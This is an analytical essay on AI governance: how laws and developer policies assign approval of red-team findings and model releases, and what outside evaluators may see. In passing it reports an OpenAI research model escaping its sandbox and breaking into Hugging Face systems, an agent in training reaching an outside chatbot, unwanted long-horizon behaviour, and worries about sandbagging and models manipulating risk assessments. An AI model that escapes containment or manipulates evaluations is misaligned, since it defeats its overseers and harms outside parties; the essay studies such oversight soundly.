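Suppose a red team gets instructions for a biological weapon in 3 of 200 attempts, and the developer reports that every attempt failed. If the managers knew about the 3 successes, the statement would almost certainly break the law. If an automated grader had missed them, the developer could argue that it acted in good faith. The dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to trust a grader that nobody had checked. A vague claim that the model showed "strong robustness" would be much harder to challenge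 than the false report in either case.

This gives developers a reason to write less, because a specific promise in a framework can later become evidence of a violation, while a general promise to use "appropriate" testing is hard to break. The ban should make clear claims more trustworthy, but developers may make fewer of them.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Violations include missing reports, unreported incidents, false statements and failure to follow a framework. BillTrack50 (2025), which tracks legislation, lists the $1 million maximum for the version that became law, though some accounts still give the $10 million maximum from an earlier version. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, so the public embarrassment of losing a case would probably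 matter more.

#### Reports on internal use

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Rules that apply only once a model is released don't cover this period.

California's *SB 53* covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from state public records rules, so journalists cannot obtain them with an ordinary request.

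The summaries depend on assessments the developer chose to make, and the California Legislature did not require the developer to send the underlying test results.

### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed a great deal after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise used much of California's wording but kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so descriptions of the 2025 bill are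 no longer reliable descriptions of the law.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) lists a model's release date, languages and types of output among the contents of the transparency report, as in California. A developer should therefore be able to use nearly the same report in both states.

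Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

The other important difference is that New York gives broad powers to make and enforce rules to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department could require more detailed records without a new law, so the documents due in 2028 may differ from those due in January.

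### China's signed assessments

China's rules apply more to the service people use than to the underlying model. Under measures that took effect in 2023, providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) contains a translation of the technical document, known as TC260-003, that explained how to do the assessment. The provider grades itself on each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence and submits the report when it files. If the provider does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign jointly:

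1. The organisation's legal representative.
2. The person with overall responsibility for the safety assessment, who must be the organisation's main manager or its head of cybersecurity.
3. The person responsible for the legal part of the assessment, who must be the main manager or the head of legal affairs.

A legal representative who is also head of cybersecurity or legal affairs may sign in both capacities, with a note explaining this, so in a small company the three signatures may come from two people.

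The document doesn't explain what the signatures mean. A report can conclude that the service only partially meets the requirements, and the same three people would still sign it. The signatures therefore look more like confirmation that the report is accurate than acceptance of the residual risk or permission to release. They still make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they never saw the results.

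It is less certain whether the signature rule still applies. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and has no signature rule. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. The filing authorities can set their own requirements for reports, so providers may still have to supply the signatures.

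The new standard keeps the main requirement that at least 90% of sampled answers be free of 31 listed risks. It moves the detailed test methods to a reference appendix. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests a random sample of at least 1,000. Separate tests check that the service refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

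These figures make the results easy to check, but a single average can hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank can include as few as 50 questions about the promotion of terrorism, and a service that answered all 50 unsafely and everything else safely would still score 97.5%. The minimums for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider can also choose the other 870 from subjects on which its service does well. A separate pass mark for each risk would mostly fix both problems.

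The 31 risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and copyright. They do not specifically include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are the main focus of the EU's and California's rules. A Chinese assessment and an EU Model Report could therefore both be complete and have very little in common.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because competition in China is intense and companies release models rapidly. But the 2023 measures do let authorities issue warnings, order companies to correct problems and suspend the service. For a company that depends on one chatbot, suspension could cost far more than a California fine.

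### US federal purchasing

The US government has used its buying power to obtain documents that no general federal law requires. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying large language models. Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
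- guidance for users
- a way for users to report unsatisfactory answers.

If an agency needs more information, it can ask about training, evaluations, added controls and changes made by companies other than the original developer. OMB advises agencies not to demand highly sensitive material such as model weights.

The memorandum carries out President Trump's July 2025 order on "unbiased" AI, which requires models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The state laws have a quite different purpose. OMB doesn't prescribe what a system card must contain, so an agency could collect every required document and still know little about how well a model resists jailbreaks. Suppliers that already publish cards will have little extra work.

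Nobody has to sign the card, and the agency does not have to publish what it receives. A supplier that breaks the contract's terms and does not correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

### What the public sees

The table compares the public documents with those that go only to a regulator or buyer.

| Rules | Public | Regulator or buyer only | Who signs or answers | Main penalty |
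|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summary of training content; in some cases, summaries of the framework and Model Report | Technical documentation on request; full Model Report; incident reports | The company, with no named signatory | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The company, with no named signatory | Up to $1 million per violation |
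| New York | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | Suitable uses, limitations, and a summary of models and algorithms | Full assessment report | Three responsible people under the 2024 document | Suspension of the service |
| US federal purchasing | Nothing further | Cards, policies and any extra information requested | The supplier | Loss of the contract and removal costs |

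The EU's rules produce the most thorough document but guarantee the public little of it. Companies that follow the Code must publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in its card for Claude Opus 5. If the earlier assessment is wrong, outsiders may have no newer document in which to find the mistake.

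California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for every new frontier model but gives state officials little information to check it against. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries about internal use, but not the red team's findings. If a large developer publishes a misleading account of its tests, the Attorney General will probably learn of it from an employee or an outside researcher. The law's whistleblower protections are therefore important for enforcing its ban on false statements.

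The AI Office can more easily notice a mismatch because it can read the full Model Report beside the public system card, but it needs staff with the right skills to do so. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, and warned that hiring would have to become much faster and pay would have to rise. Even if staff find a discrepancy, they can't simply publish the evidence or send it to California, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

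## Who approves the findings and the release inside a company?

Few laws require a named person to sign, so each developer's own policy mostly determines who accepts a red team's findings and who permits a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee does both. Anthropic has given the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft and Meta have left it to senior managers, and Google DeepMind to internal councils. None of these arrangements gives the model's testers a veto.

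METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature these policies share, meaning that developers intend to set up internal and external oversight. The policies vary much more in how precisely they describe this oversight. OpenAI's gives the most detail on how a test result leads to a decision.

### One finding's route through OpenAI

Suppose the dangerous instructions in the earlier example, which a red team still got in 3 of 200 attempts after a fix, were for a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes four steps between that result and a release:

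1. **Safety staff write two reports.** The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, the residual risk and any limitations of the evidence. The 3 remaining successes belong in the second report.
2. **The Safety Advisory Group reviews them.** This internal group of OpenAI leaders can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
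3. **Leadership decides.** The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person accepts the residual risk and makes the "go/no-go" decision.
4. **The board can intervene.** Its Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness is responsible for much of the first step. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company's advertisement for the job listed duties including developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds.

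At OpenAI, the same person accepts the risk and permits the release, although these are separate acts. The company's framework at least makes clear who accepts the risk, which many documentation standards and laws do not.

The route covers only findings about the three kinds of dangerous ability that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, and only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a red team finds that a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, staff handle the problem under other policies, and the framework doesn't name anyone who must accept that risk.

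OpenAI also expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. This is reasonable when a model changes only slightly, but one new jailbreak can undermine an old Safeguards Report. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, so a review depends on someone recognising the jailbreak as such evidence.

The framework sets no minimum time for the review. SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra came four days before the release. That may be enough time to confirm a fix, but it leaves little time to commission another round of attacks.

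### What the advisory group can do

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model, and can request deeper tests or an outside expert's opinion. But it only advises on the release itself. OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. A member who wants another term has some reason not to oppose too many launches. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't specifically require a record of dissent, so leadership could receive a clear recommendation without learning that the group was divided.

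Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The tester who achieved the 3 remaining successes could use the summary to check whether the group treated them as a serious problem, and report a concern if it left them out.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment but not the group's recommendation, so readers of a system card can't tell whether leadership followed the group's advice.

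### The board's committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In its update on voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions, but doesn't require its approval for each release. In an earlier account of its governance, OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with safety and security staff, and the full board periodic briefings. The direct contact is important because a committee that heard only from executives would rely on the people it supervises for its information.

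Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had many other times asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the testimony and calls it "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is attempting oversight.

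Two requests show that the committee is willing to slow a launch. To judge whether it does so often enough, an outsider would also need to know how many launches it approved over safety staff's objections.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new policy adds a written justification and another board. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

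The EU's Code of Practice requires this justification, including the conditions under which it would fail. It is informed by recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. In the example, OpenAI would have to explain why 3 successes in 200 attempts were tolerable. It might cite the account bans that stop most attackers before they succeed, and add that the justification would fail if attackers found a way to evade the bans. A later reviewer would find this explanation much more useful than a signature.

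The other addition is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The policy doesn't explain whether they could stop a European release that OpenAI's leadership had approved. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments, and under that framework the chief executive makes the decision.

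The two policies also set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that might kill 200 people would count under this policy but fall well below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The advisory group has a role in both policies, but the Preparedness Framework, the older of the two, describes its duties much more fully.

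OpenAI has set three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory". It prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. That may work better against influence campaigns, but whoever decides on a release has no agreed level against which to compare a red team's findings.

The advisory group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the policy. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. The public may therefore learn of a change only after OpenAI has released a model under the new rules.

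### Reviews before staff use and before release

In its November 2026 account of managing frontier risk, OpenAI described how a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. Each model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

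During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff can use a model for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure, so its behaviour matters much more. Before allowing staff to use the model this way, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves, and installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

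The review before public release adds broader safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. Staff also re-examine alerts from the period of internal use. A red-teaming finding can therefore affect more than one decision. For example, a model that sometimes sends files to the wrong place might be acceptable in an isolated research environment but not on an employee's computer.

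The advisory group's role in these reviews is less certain than its role in the Preparedness Framework. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check the decisions at each stage, under the supervision of the Safety and Security Committee. Its authority over disclosure is firmer. Any employee can nominate a safety incident for publication, and the group decides if people disagree about publishing it.

An early review can miss a problem that ordinary use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company used the failures to build new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Pausing was the right response, and it shows why an approval should include the conditions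 for withdrawing it.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face. A company that reviews models only before public release would not have reviewed this one.

OpenAI had not been monitoring it either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that matches safeguards to estimated ability has this weakness, because a low estimate also weakens the checks that might expose the error. OpenAI has since required closer monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes about 20% more computing.

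Someone also has to be ready to stop a job. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help only if whoever sees the alert is authorized to give the order or can quickly reach someone who is.

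### Whether the revised Preparedness Framework is in force

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, said stronger safeguards were needed because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

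As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, so that version remains the best public guide to who decides. OpenAI has continued to apply the existing thresholds. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and in November OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating. On 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its proposals for safety documentation during training.

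Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives decision-makers poor guidance on models that reach Critical capability. It contains detailed examples of safeguards for High capability but none for Critical. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

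OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its September announcement about Astra then described the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. Stating a standard is better than releasing the model without one, but OpenAI settled this one while preparing a particular product, when it already knew which safeguards it had and how much a delay would cost. A reviewer of the approval would want to know whether the advisory group had agreed to the standard before it saw how Astra performed.

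### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times in less than five months, between version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic says its current governance commitments have similar aims to those in its previous policy, so the earlier arrangement is a useful starting point.

Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, staff wrote a report on a model's abilities or safeguards and asked other internal teams for criticism. The report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two made the final decision on whether the model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to send the decision, the report and any feedback to the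 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors.

Telling the board and the trust before proceeding was better than briefing them afterwards because it gave them a chance to object, but version 2.2 didn't require either of them to agree. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions, which looks much more like a veto than the OpenAI advisory group's power to recommend does.

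The strength of that veto depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to it. Someone that senior can refuse a chief executive more easily than a middle manager could, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. But a co-founder who helps direct the company's research also has a large stake in its success.

#### What they approve

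Before Version 3, Anthropic committed to safeguards that would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It now publishes Risk Reports that explain its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks of training or deploying its models. It also separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

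Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This could be true, and Anthropic is open about the change, but the change makes an approver's job harder to check. A limit on risk can be compared with test results, at least roughly, while a claim that the benefits outweigh the risks needs an estimate of those benefits from a company that earns money by releasing the model.

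OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause on competitors, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would let an outsider see when competition had affected an approval. Anthropic also has commitments that depend on competitors. It aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

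A Risk Report also differs from a decision about a single release. Between reports, Anthropic often relies on comparisons with models it has already assessed, so whoever approves a release has to decide whether the last Risk Report still applies.

Approvers will also need to know how much of the evidence comes from AI. Anthropic warns that once models can automate most AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating it. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. Because the final approver can also be a source of risk, it suggests that at that level of ability, controls should stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its usage policy. These controls are an industry recommendation, not a firm commitment.

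### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

These three companies described their approvals more briefly in the frameworks they published in February 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires that an appropriate governance body find a model's safety case adequate before Google makes the model generally available, if the model has reached a capability threshold. The framework gives several councils as examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than one executive, but is harder to hold responsible when the public doesn't know who is on it or how they voted.

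At Microsoft, executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The policy separates the argument about residual risk from the release decision more clearly than most do. Because the officers can delegate, it is difficult to know how senior the approver was for any given model.

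Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, research and product teams review the residual risk, with specialists from other fields as needed. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta doesn't specify who is on that team. That omission matters most for open-weight releases, because Meta can't undo them.

The table is based on the version of each policy described here. The Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta entries are from February 2025, and the companies may have changed their arrangements since.

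| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who is named publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board | The chief executive and the chair of the board committee, but the policy names no advisory group members |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | Staff who write the reports, after internal criticism | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently either approver; the board and trust receive the decision first | Both approvers |
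| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | The same body | Councils, but not their members |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | General board oversight, with no specific veto | Job titles only |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body specified | Nobody |

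In all five companies, a red teamer can describe a finding and perhaps recommend a delay, but other people decide how prominently the finding appears in the report that leadership reads. None of the five policies, as described here, guarantees that the final approver sees the red team's own report unedited. OpenAI's comes fairly close, because the advisory group reviews "all other relevant materials" as well as the two main reports.

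### Pressure on the people in the middle

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years there. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI works by "trial and error", looking for problems after release and improving its safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The Hugging Face breach was one of his examples.

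The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that Robinson thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This fits what the company did after July, when it paused training and added monitoring. But it doesn't really answer Robinson's complaint that OpenAI tends to strengthen its safeguards after something has gone wrong.

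Robinson's account deserves weight because he was responsible for the documents that explained these decisions to the public. But it is one person's view, and it concerns the company's culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, a better approval procedure would help only partly. An advisory group with a week to review a model, surrounded by colleagues who expect it to launch, may approve things it would question if it had a month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that Robinson wants the kind of care taken at nuclear plants. That would probably mean more paperwork and fewer releases.

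The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The dispute matters for approvals because the team's staff produce the evidence, and the advisory group can judge only what reaches it. If OpenAI spread the work among product teams, the people writing a Safeguards Report might answer to managers with a launch date to meet.

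Bot Mutiny also notes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The reports do not link the dismissals to Robinson's departure, and companies have legitimate reasons to protect such information. But such dismissals can make other employees more cautious about raising concerns, even through approved channels, unless the company clearly explains what it permits.

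### Should executives have the final decision?

The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The case for doing so is that the executive who accepts the residual risk is usually also responsible for revenue, and is under pressure from investors, customers and competitors to release the model soon. The harm from a bad decision would fall mostly on other people. If the group has found the safeguards inadequate, the person with the strongest incentive to disagree should not be able to overrule it alone.

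However, there are good arguments for leaving the decision with executives. A single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee whose members can blame each other. The advisory group considers only a few extreme risks, while an executive can also consider other matters, such as a legal problem, a security weakness in the company's computers or the benefits of a medical use.

Requiring a group to approve every deployment could also delay urgent fixes. If OpenAI discovered that a model already in use was helping people build weapons, the group's review could hold up a safer replacement. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, which would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

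A veto might also change the group's advice. Members who can only recommend have little to lose by being blunt. If they could cancel a product worth billions of dollars, executives would care much more about whom they appointed. Under the present rules, leadership could replace a stubborn group within a year. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would work only if someone other than leadership chose the members and protected them from removal.

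A more limited change would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. Executives could still override the group, but before the release they would have to send the Safety and Security Committee their written reasons, the group's recommendation and any dissent. The committee would then have a few days to object. The company could release a repair immediately and have it reviewed the same way afterwards.

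The system card could then include one sentence on whether leadership followed the group's advice. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. It would give executives a reason to take objections seriously, since they would have to defend an override in public if the model later caused harm. OpenAI already documents the group's reasoning and its own justification for accepting the risk, so this would take little extra work.

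The committee would still depend mostly on evidence from inside the company. Microsoft leaves the release decision to its own executives, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside testing by companies and qualified third parties. Executives might still make the final decision, but they would have at least one set of results that their own staff had not produced or edited.

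## Who decides what outside testers may see and publish?

The developer mostly decides. It chooses the testers, the version of the model they receive and the launch date that limits their time, and it usually reads their report before publication. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but private evaluators can't. Over about the past year, evaluators have gained more freedom to tell readers when a developer has cut something important.

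### The usual contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside testers sign. Some of these testers run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some are specialists who try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey.

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for the public. If a test requires more, it may provide an early version, a version trained to refuse nothing, or the model's raw chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging that would not be evident from a score alone.

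OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften criticism. Unpaid evaluators also rely on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is funded by donations but accepts access and free tokens from the companies it assesses.

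Testers also sign non-disclosure agreements. They may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing, a review that OpenAI says protects confidential information and checks facts. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and whatever the tester produced by using that model. A tester who finds a danger in a model that OpenAI never releases therefore needs the company's permission to publish the finding.

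The contract's terms are also confidential, so testers could not have freely described these restrictions themselves. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

A review that METR published in October 2025 shows how such terms work in practice. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and wanted to know whether someone could train it to become dangerous. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by training it further. Few outside groups could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise the method.

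OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. It also required their recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the elicitation, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR listed only eight as implemented in its table. The ninth is apparently one that METR considered only partly addressed. Some of the advice clearly improved the work. For example, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, and OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version because the earlier one had overestimated their performance.

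OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiments were thorough, but not whether the results crossed OpenAI's thresholds.

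METR then had to submit its own post for approval. While discussing the missing criteria, METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit in a footnote and stated that its conclusions had not changed.

The edit was small, but it removed a passage about the point on which METR was least satisfied, and readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism. They know this only because METR was able to mention the cut. Companies do have a fair reason to keep drafts private, since people write more freely if nobody will quote their first attempt.

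METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Sato, a member of METR's staff, later listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. METR again said the cuts did not affect its conclusions.

### How long testers get

Developers often don't disclose how much time outside testers had. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with help from Claude and checked some by hand. The table shows a selection of the figures.

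| Model | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, with access four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
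| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR first received GPT-5 20 business days before its release, and every other period in the table is shorter. This does not prove that anyone broke the Code, because several of the tests came before it and a developer's own staff may have had much longer than the outside testers. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, including the retest after OpenAI's fix, took about three weeks.

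An evaluator that has too little time can decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. This was more useful to readers than a hurried test would have been, because a card that names a respected evaluator can reassure people who never check how little the evaluator was able to do.

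More time before launch would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A model may do serious harm inside the company months before release, as OpenAI's research model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine through an API.

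### Standards for access and audits

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR (2025), whose staff contributed to it. The forum advises that evaluating a substantially new system often requires at least 20 business days.

AEF-1 is useful even when a developer refuses some of its conditions, because the evaluator can state in the report which ones the developer met and which it did not. Audit Cards serve a similar purpose for evaluations in general.

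*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to private information. They would use it to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

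The levels would show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust, which a phrase such as "independently reviewed" does not. For example, METR's work on gpt-oss relied on material OpenAI had selected. That is reasonable for a review of methods but would give little protection against a company that wanted to hide something. Audits at the higher levels would need far more intrusive access, which developers have so far been reluctant to grant.

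### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company:

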